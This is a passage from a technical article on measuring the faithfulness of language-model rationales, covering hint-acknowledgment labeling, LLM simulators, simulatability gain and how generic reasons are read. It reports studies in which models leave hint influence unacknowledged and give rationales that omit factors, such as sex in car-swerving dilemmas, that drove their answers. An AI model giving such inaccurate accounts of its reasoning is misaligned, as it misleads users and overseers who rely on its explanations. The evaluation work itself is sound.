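The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the reader's overall rate of 14% is close to the human 16%. That is accurate enough to estimate how often models acknowledge hints, but not to decide which rationales acknowledge them. Zaman and Srivastava needed to know which ones did, because they ran further tests on those that did not. They therefore repeated the tests on rationales that contained no words related to the hint, and the overall trends held.

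The false acknowledgments raise more doubt about Gemma 3 4B's score of nearly 0.9 for mentioning the professor at least once in sixteen rationales. The reader wrongly found an acknowledgment in 9 of 84 rationales that contained none, or 11%. If such errors were independent, sixteen such rationales would produce at least one false acknowledgment 84% of the time. The errors can't have been that common for every model, since the other two scored below 0.5, but they may account for some of Gemma's score.

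Human labels help most when the labelers work blind. In *SpatialChain (2026)*, a benchmark of spatial reasoning about images, six annotators scored each chain of thought without knowing which model wrote it or what score the judge model had given it. The judge's average distance from the human consensus was 0.14 for correctness but 0.27 for faithfulness. In 56 cases, the judge gave a low faithfulness score and people gave a high one. The judge had marked down chains that reached the right answer without using the annotated relations between objects, while people looking at the image found the same chains reasonable. Better labeling would not remove this disagreement, because the judge and the people used different evidence.

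A third label can avoid forcing vague rationales into "yes" or "no". *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So (2026)* let its reader label an explanation evasive if it gave no clear cause. The reader matched the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of 500 explanations. Most of the disagreements involved weak hints at a reason, such as a statement that the model "had some concerns" about including something. This raw match rate is encouraging, but it depends on how common each label was.

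### Several readers and a published prompt

Using several readers guards against one model's random mistakes but does little about a misunderstanding they all share. Three models given the same badly worded instruction can all make the same error, and a majority vote will then make the wrong reading look reliable. Readers with deliberately different instructions are more informative, provided that the tester reports their results separately. Disagreements between readers also show which rationales most need human review.

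Publishing the exact prompt lets others see which standard a reader applied, which a summary may not show. Hong and colleagues also ran a test with hints, and in their text they describe the reader, Qwen3-32B, as judging whether the model explicitly reveals that it relied on the hint. Under the much looser prompt in their appendix, any explicit or implicit sign that the model was aware of the hint is enough, even if the model rejects it. In their example, a user suggests that a lemon costs $0.10, and the model works out $0.40 and tells the user that the suggestion was incorrect, which counts as acknowledging the hint. Under Sonnet's instructions in Young's study, the same response would have received the opposite label.

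Lenient labeling can also lower the score. Hong and colleagues compared the reader's label with a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the hint influenced it. If the probe detects no influence in the lemon case, the labels conflict and the rationale counts as unfaithful, even though the model accurately reported rejecting the suggestion. Conflicts of this type made up 9.0% of the results for Qwen3-8B. In another 10.1%, the probe detected an influence but the reader found no acknowledgment of it. Some of the 9.0% might be honest rejections, which we can tell only because the prompt was published.

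### Fixing the reading and hiding the outcome

A tester who tries several prompts and sees the resulting scores can pick the one that gives the preferred answer, perhaps without meaning to. Chua and Evans found in early experiments that changing the reader's prompt changed the absolute rates but affected all their models similarly. Their main finding, that reasoning models acknowledge cues more often than others, therefore probably doesn't depend on the choice of prompt, but the 59% figure does. Testers who write down the prompt and the rules for borderline cases before scoring any rationales can't choose them based on the results, though the reading they chose may still be wrong.

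The reader shouldn't know the results either. If the loan reader has seen that the model mostly declined at 48,000 and mostly approved at 64,000, it can set the threshold at 64,000 and produce a claim that is certain to pass. Young told the readers in the prompt that the target model had changed its answer to match the hint, which may have encouraged them to interpret vague phrases as admissions. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. Chua and Evans did not mention a change of answer in the question they gave their reader. They also tested the reader on responses in which the cue had not changed the answer, to see how often it reported an influence that wasn't there. After they accounted for these false alarms, reasoning models still scored higher than non-reasoning models.

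Complete blinding is difficult with chains of thought because they usually end with the answer. The tester can cut off the last lines, but those lines may contain an acknowledgment of the hint. Blinding is easier for a post-hoc explanation like the loan sentence, since the tester can withhold the results for every other application.

### Translating the claim back

Finally, the tester can have a person or language model translate the formal claim back into ordinary prose, and then compare the result with the original. The predicate for the loan might become "She would be approved at any income of 48,000 or more, if nothing else changed." The new number and the missing "probably" are much easier to notice when this sentence is next to the model's than in a line of code. The translator should see only the formal claim, because a language model that has also seen the rationale may restore the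 hedges and hide what the formal claim changed.

Translating labels back also shows when a reader has confused mentioning a suggestion with relying on it. If the reader labels the chemistry trace as acknowledging the professor's influence, the label translates back as "I chose B because the professor suggested it." According to the trace, the model worked out B for itself, so a person comparing the two will see that the label is wrong. The check is less useful when the original is ambiguous. "Her income had to be higher" and "her income had to be higher relative to the loan" are both fair translations of "rather low for the amount", and someone still has to choose between them.

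## Language models as simulators: predicting behavior from a rationale

A tester can also test a rationale without first turning it into a formal claim, such as that the loan model approves applicants like this one from 48,000 upward. The tester gives a simulator the rationale and a new application, has it predict the target model's answer, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. If the simulator predicts an approval at 48,000, it has interpreted the rationale as implying one. This method is quick and works for rationales that are hard to turn into a rule. However, it leaves no written record of how the simulator interpreted the rationale, so the tester has no claim to translate back into prose and check.

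### Prediction as entailment

Chen and colleagues say they were the first to test free-prose rationales on new inputs in this way. In another of their examples, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, which contains bacon, is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't often eat pork. Anyone who believed this rationale would expect GPT-4 to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly isn't hard to find there.

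Like a human annotator, a language model acting as the simulator has to predict what the rationale logically implies, even when the rationale is absurd and a sensible model would answer differently. In a worked example that Chen and colleagues gave their language-model simulators, the target model's rationale is that an elephant weighs about 1 pound and so could not easily defeat a macaque. The simulator should therefore predict that the target model would also answer "no" when asked whether an elephant can defeat a tiger.

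When the rationale implies nothing about the new question, the simulator answers that it cannot guess. Such questions drop out, and the score for a rationale is its precision, the share of the remaining predictions that turn out right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

Here $C^*$ is the set of new inputs for which the simulator made a prediction, $h(x')$ is its prediction for input $x'$, and $o(x')$ is the target model's answer. The bracket is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise.

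Letting simulators abstain can greatly change the score. Suppose two simulators read the loan model's original rationale, that the applicant's income is "rather low for the amount".

| Application (invented data) | Model's usual answer | Cautious simulator | Bold simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 38,000 | Decline | Cannot tell | Approve |
| Income 48,000 | Decline | Cannot tell | Approve |
| Income 64,000 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
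| Loan 10,000 | Decline | Cannot tell | Approve |
| Permanent job | Approve | Cannot tell | Decline |
| Precision | | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

The bold simulator predicts approval after any raise or for any smaller loan, and treats factors the rationale omits as irrelevant. The cautious one predicts approval only when the applicant's income has doubled. Both readings are plausible, but the same rationale scores 100% with one simulator and 20% with the other.

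Precision therefore needs to come with the share of inputs that got a prediction. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, this share was 58.7%. Without it, a vague rationale has an advantage, because it implies an answer only in the easiest cases. (Chen and colleagues also score generality, which is how varied the inputs with a prediction are.)

### Checks on the simulators

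Chen and colleagues had three people judge each new question and used Cohen's kappa to compare their judgments with those of two language models. Their second task was to choose the more helpful of two replies to an online post.

| Agreement (kappa) | StrategyQA | Choosing the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| GPT-4 with people | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| GPT-3.5 with people | 0.339 | 0.058 |

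GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Chen and colleagues therefore used it as the simulator for the second task, where they judged it less noisy than the human annotators, and kept people for StrategyQA. But matching human agreement shows little when people barely agree with each other. A kappa of 0.265 suggests that the annotators had no settled shared interpretation for GPT-4 to match.

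They also checked whether precision falls when a rationale is bad. They took questions that the target model answered correctly and made it write a rationale for the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, below the 50% that random guessing would get on yes-or-no questions. This is an easy test to pass, though, because a rationale for the wrong answer also misinforms the simulator about the model's answer. A rationale that supports the model's real answer with the wrong reason is harder to detect.

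### Precision in 2023

The main results concern models from 2023, so the levels may not hold for current ones.

| Precision | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| More helpful reply | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-4's rationales were more precise than GPT-3.5's on both tasks. Neither type of rationale was consistently ahead. (The text of the paper reverses the table on this point, giving chain of thought a small lead on StrategyQA and post-hoc explanations a small lead on the other task.)

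Chen and colleagues also had people rate each rationale's plausibility, based on its factual correctness and coherence. Among the four rationales for each question, plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). The plausibility ratings were noisy, with different raters' scores correlating at only 0.388, but that much noise could not hide a strong relationship. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behavior any easier to predict.

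It is hard to tell from these figures how much the rationales helped. Average precision on StrategyQA was 79.8%, but the models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly. If the new questions were about as hard, a simulator that ignored the rationale and always gave the right answer would have matched the models about 76% of the time.

### Measuring what the rationale adds

The remedy is to have the simulator predict without the rationale as well. This baseline also deals with leakage, where the rationale contains the answer the simulator is supposed to predict. In older tests, the simulator predicted the answer to the same question that the rationale explained, which is trivial if the rationale ends "so the answer is no". Chen and colleagues trace this problem to work by Peter Hase and colleagues in 2020.

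Using new questions removes the most obvious leakage, but the first answer can still be a useful clue. A model that declined an applicant at 32,000 will probably decline her at 33,000, whatever reason it gave. For this reason, Mayne and colleagues include the first answer in the baseline. Their simulator always gets the original question, the target model's answer to it and the new question. It makes one prediction from these alone and another with the rationale added. The simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy:

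$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

A simulator that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

The normalized gain is the net share of the simulator's errors that the rationale removes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the gain is 0.04 divided by 0.20, or 0.20. If accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, the gain is 0.04 divided by 0.40, or 0.10. Accuracy rises by 4 percentage points in both cases, but the first gain is twice as large because the simulator made half as many errors without the rationale.

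A high baseline also magnifies losses and random variation. A fall from 95% to 85% gives a normalized gain of −2, while a fall from 60% to 50% gives −0.25. A large normalized gain can come from a useful rationale or from a small denominator, so a tester should report both accuracies as well.

The choice of baseline can also change which model looks best. When Mayne and colleagues removed the first answer from the baseline for the Qwen 3 models, the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, went from the lowest gain to the highest. It gave nearly the same answer to everything, so seeing one answer made the others much easier to predict. With the first answer removed from the baseline, this benefit was counted as part of the gain from the rationale.

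### Results for 18 recent models

In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of original and new inputs, mostly records of patients, employees and bank customers, and averaged the results over five simulators: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

The rationales improved prediction for every target model. Accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 points, and the normalized gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Five of the 18 show the spread:

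| Target model | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale | Gain (points) | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% |

With the rationale, the simulators predicted Gemini 3 Flash more accurately than they predicted any other model. It ranks only tenth by normalized gain because it was also the easiest to predict without a rationale. Measuring only accuracy with the rationale, as Chen and colleagues did, would have ranked it first. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest normalized gain. Larger Qwen 3 models had higher normalized gains, but Mayne and colleagues found no such trend among the proprietary models.

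These averages include some cases in which the rationales made the simulators' predictions worse. Averaged over all the target models, the normalized gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but 6.0% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30.4%.

Mayne and colleagues also counted how often all five simulators predicted wrongly when given the rationale. Among the ten models reported, the share ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to guess from 1994 US census data whether a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000. It answered yes and called her occupation the dominant factor. It answered no for a black, divorced woman whose details were otherwise the same. The rationale had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so the simulators predicted another yes.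 Because both details changed at once, the case doesn't show which of them mattered.

Mayne and colleagues call such rationales highly misleading, which is a stronger claim than the count supports. The count can include inputs that every simulator would have gotten wrong even without the rationale. Some of these inputs may have been hard to predict, and the rationale may have failed to help without misleading the simulators. A tester could separate these cases by counting only the inputs on which simulators were right without the rationale and wrong with it.

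### Rationales written by another model

A positive gain doesn't prove that a model reported its own reasons, because any sensible argument for the answer might have helped the simulator just as much. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each rationale with one that a model from a different family had given for the same answer.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been there for less than three years, while Sonnet stressed her low salary and entry-level position given her age and education. For a new employee with a higher degree and a longer time in the job, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet again predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's new answer correctly when given that model's rationale, but incorrectly when given the other model's.

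Few cases were that clear. On average, a model's own rationales did better than borrowed ones, but not by much:

| Family of the target model | Normalized gain, own rationales | Normalized gain, other models' rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. A model's own rationales helped simulators more than borrowed ones did, and the difference was statistically reliable in every family, including Gemma 3, whose models don't write out hidden reasoning that they could draw on when explaining themselves. But borrowed rationales still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the simulators was available to a model that had seen only the question and the answer.

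The rationales may still be true. Models trained on similar text may weigh a patient's age or an employee's salary similarly, in which case one model's reasons would describe another's behavior fairly well. But a gain of 30% is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The few points by which a model's own rationales outperform another model's are better evidence, so a tester who wants to know whether a model reports its own reasons should measure that difference.

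### What the simulator brings with it

Some predictions depend on facts that the rationale doesn't contain. As in the example of pigs and chopsticks, the simulator can apply the reasoning correctly and still be wrong if the target model doesn't know the missing fact. The simulator's knowledge can also hide a useless rationale. If the simulator and the target model believe the same things, the simulator can correctly predict the target's answer by answering the new question itself.

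A rationale can also make simulators less likely to predict changes that don't occur. On inputs where the target model kept its first answer, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the rationale and 18.2% with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17.2% and 11.8%. Perhaps the simulators treated being shown an altered input as evidence that the alteration mattered. Whatever the cause, part of the gain came from predicting fewer changes. This may partly explain why borrowed rationales worked so well, since any good argument for the first answer is also a reason to expect the same answer again.

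The opposite problem is anchoring, in which the simulator repeats the target model's first answer too readily. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured how often two simulators did this on StrategyQA, with and without rationales from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, using seven ways of producing the new questions. The effect of the rationales varied widely. With GPT-4's post-hoc explanations and new questions also written by GPT-4, the stronger simulator repeated the first answer 8.1 points less often when it had the rationale. Where the first answer was factually wrong, the drop was 29.5 points, the largest for that simulator in any condition. In many other conditions the drop was under 10 points, and in some the simulator repeated wrong answers slightly more often.

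Hong and Roth regard the drops as a correction, because they consider anchoring on a wrong answer clearly undesirable. But the simulator is meant to predict what the target model does, including its mistakes. A model that treats an elephant as weighing 1 pound will make related mistakes elsewhere, and the simulator should predict those too. The drops show that the rationales changed the predictions, but only the accuracy figures can show whether the changes were improvements.

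### Strong and weak simulators

The same rationales produce smaller gains when the simulator is stronger. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, they raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, a gain of 11.9 points, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, a gain of 4.8. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible gives 34% and 23%, which narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. The Gemini 3 Flash figures rest on about a sixth as many predictions, so the two models' results may not be fully comparable.

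The choice of simulator had less effect on the ranking of the 18 target models. Agreement between the five simulators' rankings was 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement rose to 0.95 between averages over four of the five simulators, but any two of those averages share three simulators, so they were bound to be similar. The ranking of two models is therefore more trustworthy than a claim that one model's rationales achieve a gain of 35%, which holds only for a particular set of simulators.

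Hong and Roth found a similar difference between simulators. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the simulator, mean gains were 30.2 points for chains of thought and 31.5 for post-hoc explanations. With GPT-4.1, they were 14.9 and 15.6. Hong and Roth attribute the smaller gains to GPT-4.1's higher baseline, which leaves less room to improve.

Their scoring also contributes to it. The simulators could answer that they couldn't guess, and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong prediction. One condition, with GPT-4's chains of thought and new questions written by GPT-4, shows the effect:

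| | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without rationale | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with rationale | GPT-4.1, without rationale | GPT-4.1, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a prediction | 56.6% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Right when it made one | 84.3% | 88.2% | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Right overall, abstentions counted as wrong | 47.6% | 80.7% | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Right overall, abstentions settled by a coin (calculated) | 69.3% | 85.0% | 77.6% | 85.0% |

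With the rationale, both simulators made predictions in far more cases, but those predictions were only slightly more accurate. A simulator that sees only a yes-or-no answer is right to abstain, but counting abstentions as errors puts its accuracy below chance. Replacing abstentions with coin flips reduces the rationale's accuracy gain from 33 points to 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 15 to 7 for GPT-4.1. A rationale that lets someone predict more cases is still useful, but a single accuracy figure can't distinguish it from one that makes the predictions more accurate.

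Hong and Roth also tested 28 student volunteers, who had to guess yes or no every time. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with GPT-4's rationales. With 700 guesses in each round, a difference that small could easily be chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. They always saw the rationale in the second round, so a second look at the questions may have added to their confidence. Even so, if the rationales were more plausible than informative, one would expect confidence to rise a lot and accuracy hardly at all, as happened here. One participant switched from a correct answer to a wrong one because the rationale compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

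The volunteers' results also cast doubt on using language models in place of people. GPT-3.5 Turbo's yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' about 60% of the time, and GPT-4.1's about 57%, while random guessing would match about 50%. GPT-4 agreed well with people in 2023, but those people were annotators who had passed a qualifying test and were judging what a rationale logically implied. That agreement may not extend to ordinary users who are guessing what a model will do.

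### When a rationale adds nothing

A low gain could mean that the rationale is unfaithful, or that the simulator could already predict the answers without it. Hong and Roth's results include a clear example of the latter. They made one set of new questions by adding background facts to the original question. GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to these with 82.2% accuracy without the chains of thought and 83.2% with them, a gain of 1 point. On the questions that GPT-4 wrote, the gain was 14.9 points. The rationales were the same in both tests, so their faithfulness can't explain the difference.

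The same problem could arise with the loan model. Suppose its rationale accurately stated that the applicant's income was low and her work temporary, and that either twice the income or a permanent job would usually get her approved. An experienced loan officer who knew only that the model had declined her might well have predicted both approvals without the rationale. The rationale would then produce no gain in predictive accuracy, even though it is true and would be useful to the applicant, who doesn't know how lenders decide. The simulator's knowledge should therefore roughly match that of the people who will use the rationale.

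A simulator can also fail to use information in the rationale. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that short explanations produced higher gains than full chains of thought, which were more than five times as long. The simulators may have had trouble finding the relevant parts in the long version, or the short explanations may have been better because the prompt asked for the most important factors. A stronger simulator might extract more from the long version, but it would also depend less on explanations.

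To find out why a gain is low, the tester can look at the inputs that the simulator got wrong without the rationale. If there are hardly any, the test had little room to show a benefit and the result is inconclusive. If there are many and the rationale corrected few of them, the tester can check how the simulator responded when given the rationale. Abstentions suggest that the rationale was too vague to imply an answer, while confident wrong predictions suggest that it was false or that the simulator misread it. Asking the simulator to state the rule it applied makes its interpretation explicit, which helps to distinguish a false rationale from a misread one.

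The tester should run the baseline twice, because some errors are due to chance and a second attempt would fix them even without a rationale. Only corrections beyond the number fixed by the second baseline run count in the rationale's favor.

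## Which inputs a general reason covers

When a model gave "all birds can fly" as its reason for answering that eagles can fly, the word "all" made the penguin question a fair test. Most rationales don't include that word. If the model had written "birds can fly", it could have answered that penguins can't without contradicting itself, since people who know about penguins also say that birds can fly. Linguists call such sentences generics, which describe a kind without specifying how many of its members the description fits. "Low income means risk" is a generic, and so is the rule many readers would take from the loan model's sentence, that the model declines applicants with low incomes.

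### How many exceptions a generic allows

Counting exceptions doesn't settle whether a generic is true. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1% of ticks do, and reject "humans are right-handed", although more than 90% are. Oxford Research Encyclopedias' *Genericity* lists generics that are presumably all true, although one holds for all dogs, another for rather few Frenchmen and a third for no individual giant panda. So a tester who rewrites a generic with "all" or "most" changes the claim.

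People also accept generics on weak evidence and then draw strong conclusions from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which people learned what share of an unfamiliar kind of animal had some property. They often accepted the generic when the share was 50%, 30% or even 10%, particularly if the property was dangerous. When people got the generic instead and had to estimate the share, their estimates often reached 100%. (For familiar animals, the estimates were more realistic.)

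"Borrowers with low incomes default" describes a harm, so a lender might accept it as true when only a few of them default, while a reader might take it to mean nearly all do. A model trained on human writing may use generic sentences like this one in the same way. The tester must then choose between the weak claim that would justify the sentence and the strong claim readers take from it. If the purpose is to find out whether rationales mislead people, the strong claim is the one to test.

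### Four readings and what would refute them

"The model declines applicants with low incomes" has at least four readings.

| Reading | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | The model usually declines each one of them | One such applicant whom it usually approves |
| Majority | It declines most of them | A representative sample in which it approves most |
| Normality | It declines them unless something unusual intervenes | Approvals of applicants who fit a definition of "normal" written beforehand |
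| Restricted | It declines those in some narrower class, such as contract workers | Approvals inside that class |

The normality reading comes from a theory on which "dogs have four legs" is true if every dog would have four legs when things go as normally as possible for it. The theory explains why it is reasonable to conclude that Fido has four legs until one learns that he lost one. It does not easily explain why people accept "sharks attack swimmers", since an attack is not normal behavior for a shark. The reading is also risky for a tester because anyone can excuse an exception by calling it abnormal. The loan model approves the applicant in 60% of runs if she has a permanent job. A defender of the rule could call that a special case, even though a permanent job is not unusual.

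The right reading can also depend on the conversation. The encyclopedia reports an example from the philosopher Rachel Sterken, "cats are black". If parents say this to teach a child what cats are, it seems to require that all cats be black. If someone says it in answer to a teacher who asked what colors cats come in, it requires only that some are. The encyclopedia's objection is that this flexibility could make almost any generic true. The same objection applies to a tester who chooses a reading after seeing the model's answers.

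### Classes that the words leave out

Even an explicit "every" usually covers only a limited class. A loan officer who says at the end of the day that every applicant was declined means every applicant that day. Linguists call this quantifier domain restriction, and they disagree about its source. In *On Quantifier Domain Restriction* (2000), Jason Stanley and Zoltán Gendler Szabó reject every account but their own, including Kent Bach's pragmatic account, which attributes the narrower message to how people use the sentence rather than to its meaning. On their own view, restated in *Reply To Bach And Neale* (2000), nouns always carry a hidden index that context fills with a class. On either account, the reader has to work out the class from the situation because the words don't state it.

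If each noun has its own index, one rationale can involve several classes. von Fintel (1999) quotes a passage by Dag Westerståhl about Sweden, in which "every tennis player looks like Björn Borg" but most people dislike foreign tennis players. The first phrase covers only Swedish players and the second only foreign ones, so a tester who fixed one class for the whole passage would wrongly find a contradiction.

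Adjectives can also depend on a comparison class. Stanley's *Language in Context* (2007) points out that "Jack is tall" may convey that Jack is tall for a fourth-grade student, although the meaning of "tall" doesn't determine that comparison. An income of 32,000 might be low among all the bank's applicants but ordinary among the contract workers. The same rule would cover different people depending on which group "low" is relative to.

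### Negation and word order

Quantifiers cause further trouble when they meet a negation. Suppose the loan model had written, "All applicants with low incomes are not approved." Let $L(x)$ mean that applicant $x$ has a low income and $A(x)$ that the model usually approves her. The sentence could mean either of these:

$$\forall x\,(L(x) \rightarrow \neg A(x)) \qquad\qquad \neg\forall x\,(L(x) \rightarrow A(x))$$

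Under the left formula, the model approves none of them, while under the right it doesn't approve all of them. The applicant's own results refute the first claim, because she usually gets the loan with a permanent job and the same income. They also establish the second, because she usually doesn't get it with her original application. Once one refusal has made the second claim true, no further input can refute it. The tester should have the reader write out both formulas before choosing one.

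A generic can be ambiguous even without a negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific", which could mean that typhoons in general come from there or that the region regularly produces some. "Refusals come from low incomes" is also ambiguous. If it means that declined applicants generally have low incomes, the tester should sample refusals. If it means that low incomes generally lead to refusals, the tester should sample applicants with low incomes. At a bank where nearly all applicants have low incomes, the first claim would be true even if the model ignored income.

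### The swerving car

Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a traffic dilemma that shows how the verdict depends on the way a reason is read. In the original version, four men are in a car that will hit a concrete barrier if it continues, and women are crossing the road on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both drove on, killing the men, but swerved when the sexes were swapped.

The paper's main text attributes the principle of "not taking active measures" to GPT-5.2, but in the appendix transcripts Claude used that phrase and wrote that the principle should take precedence. GPT-5.2 wrote that keeping to the current path is "generally preferred" over swerving into an occupied crossing. "Generally" allows exceptions, so a single swerve doesn't refute that statement. But GPT-5.2 also wrote, more firmly, that the car should not intentionally hit pedestrians, even ones crossing illegally,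 when there is an alternative such as the barrier. It contradicted this in the swapped dilemma, where it chose to hit the pedestrians although the barrier was still there.

On the universal reading, the car should never swerve when the numbers are equal, so the answer to the swapped dilemma is a counterexample unless a second run would have come out differently. On the majority reading, that answer is one exception, and the tester would need answers to many dilemmas with equal numbers to test the principle. On the normality reading, it could be an allowed exception only if the swapped dilemma were unusual in some way, but the only change was the sex of the people on each side.

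The principle fits both answers if it is restricted to "Don't swerve, unless staying on course would kill women and spare men." But anyone who adds this restriction accepts that sex affected the choice, which neither model had mentioned. Both models chose the option that killed the men each time, so "spare the women" fits their answers equally well without any principle about swerving.

The restricted principle can still be tested on dilemmas with four men on each side, or four women on each side, where sex can't determine the choice. If the models stay on course there, the principle may serve as a tiebreaker. Restricting it further, to dilemmas with exactly the original victims, would protect the rationale from any counterexample, but the rationale would then predict only the answer it was written to explain.

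### Ways of fixing the class

Chen and colleagues count a new question as covered by a rationale if the rationale implies an answer to it. This holds the model only to what it wrote, but it makes coverage depend on the reader, as the disagreement over turtles and sharks showed. Each rationale is also tested on different questions, and one that implies little is tested on fewer.

Mayne and colleagues instead chose inputs near the original, measuring distance by the number of features that differ. This class of inputs does not depend on the rationale, and the simulator has to make a prediction for every input in it. Using nearby inputs also excludes many questions that depend on facts missing from the rationale, such as the one about pigs and chopsticks.

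The score depends on how many differences are allowed between neighbors. When Mayne and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with limits of one, three and five differences instead of their usual two, the normalized gain fell as the limit rose. Distance also depends on how the tester divides each feature into categories. In their income data, ages 25 to 54 form one category and 55 to 64 the next, so a 54-year-old counts as closer to a 25-year-old than to a 55-year-old. They also skipped any record with fewer than ten near neighbors, so the rationales they tested were mostly about people with common combinations of features.

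A third option is the population that users care about, and Chen and colleagues recommend that users and developers choose it. For the bank, this could be the applications it expects next year. The result then depends on who applies, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the model treats every low-income applicant like the woman in the example, declining 90% of those on contracts and 40% of those with permanent jobs. If 80 of every 100 low-income applicants are contract workers, it declines 80% of the group, and the majority reading holds. If only 10 are, it declines 45%, and the majority reading fails.

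The linguist Ariel Cohen argues that a generic has to hold in every salient subgroup. This would explain why "bees are sterile" sounds false even though most bees are sterile, since queens are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments that count against this account of how people understand generics, because adults readily accept some generics that hold for only one subgroup. Cohen's requirement is still sensible for testers. Under it, the rule about low incomes would fail among permanent employees, whatever the mix of applicants.

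Finally, the tester can ask the target model to state the class before it sees any new inputs. In another dilemma, with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 did something close to this without being asked when it called its choice arbitrary and wrote that gender should be irrelevant. That reason covers every version with the sexes swapped, and it predicts that over many runs the model's choices would split the same way in each version. Mayne and colleagues note that their test could not check this prediction because it used only one answer per input.

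When a model specifies the class of inputs its reason covers, readers have much less to guess, but the class could be so narrow that the reason could hardly fail. The specified class could also be as unfaithful as the reason. It is probably best for the model to specify the class and the tester to report what share of users' inputs falls inside it.

### Measuring how general a reason is

"Muslims do not consume pork" covers fewer cases than "humans do not consume meat". To measure this difference, Chen and colleagues calculated how much the inputs in $C^*$, those for which the rationale implied an answer, differed from one another:

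$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{\substack{x',\,x'' \in C^* \\ x' \neq x''}} \alpha(x',x'')$$

Here $\alpha$ is the similarity of two inputs, so generality is 1 minus the average similarity. One of the three similarity measures divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two questions, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can pigs use chopsticks?" and "Can bears use chopsticks?" share two of four distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. If these were the only two inputs, generality would also be 0.5.

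The formula measures how much the inputs vary in wording or meaning, which doesn't always match how broadly the rule applies. Applications that differ only in income would be nearly identical as text, so a rule that settled the answer at every income from 10,000 to 100,000 would get a low score. The formula also leaves out the number of inputs covered, except that there must be at least two.

One might expect broad reasons to be wrong more often, because narrowing a universal claim can remove counterexamples but never add any. A model can avoid counterexamples by limiting its rationale to applicants with this woman's exact income, loan and contract, but then the rationale is no use for other applicants.

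Chen and colleagues found no sign of this trade-off across rationales. The correlation between generality and precision was between −0.007 and 0.017 on the yes-or-no questions and between 0.007 and 0.048 on the choice of the more helpful reply. They conclude that testers need both measures. But the result doesn't show that broad claims are as safe as narrow ones. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and narrowing a claim can discard correct predictions as well as wrong ones, so precision can rise or fall. A measure based partly on wording could also miss a real relationship.

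### What happens to "cannot tell"

Chen and colleagues leave "cannot tell" inputs out of the denominator of precision. These were 41.3% of the inputs on the yes-or-no questions and 21.5% on the choice between replies. Combining these shares with average precision gives a rough idea of what other treatments would have produced:

| Treatment of "cannot tell" | Yes-or-no questions | More helpful reply |
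|---|---|---|
| Dropped, as Chen and colleagues did | 79.8% | 89.0% |
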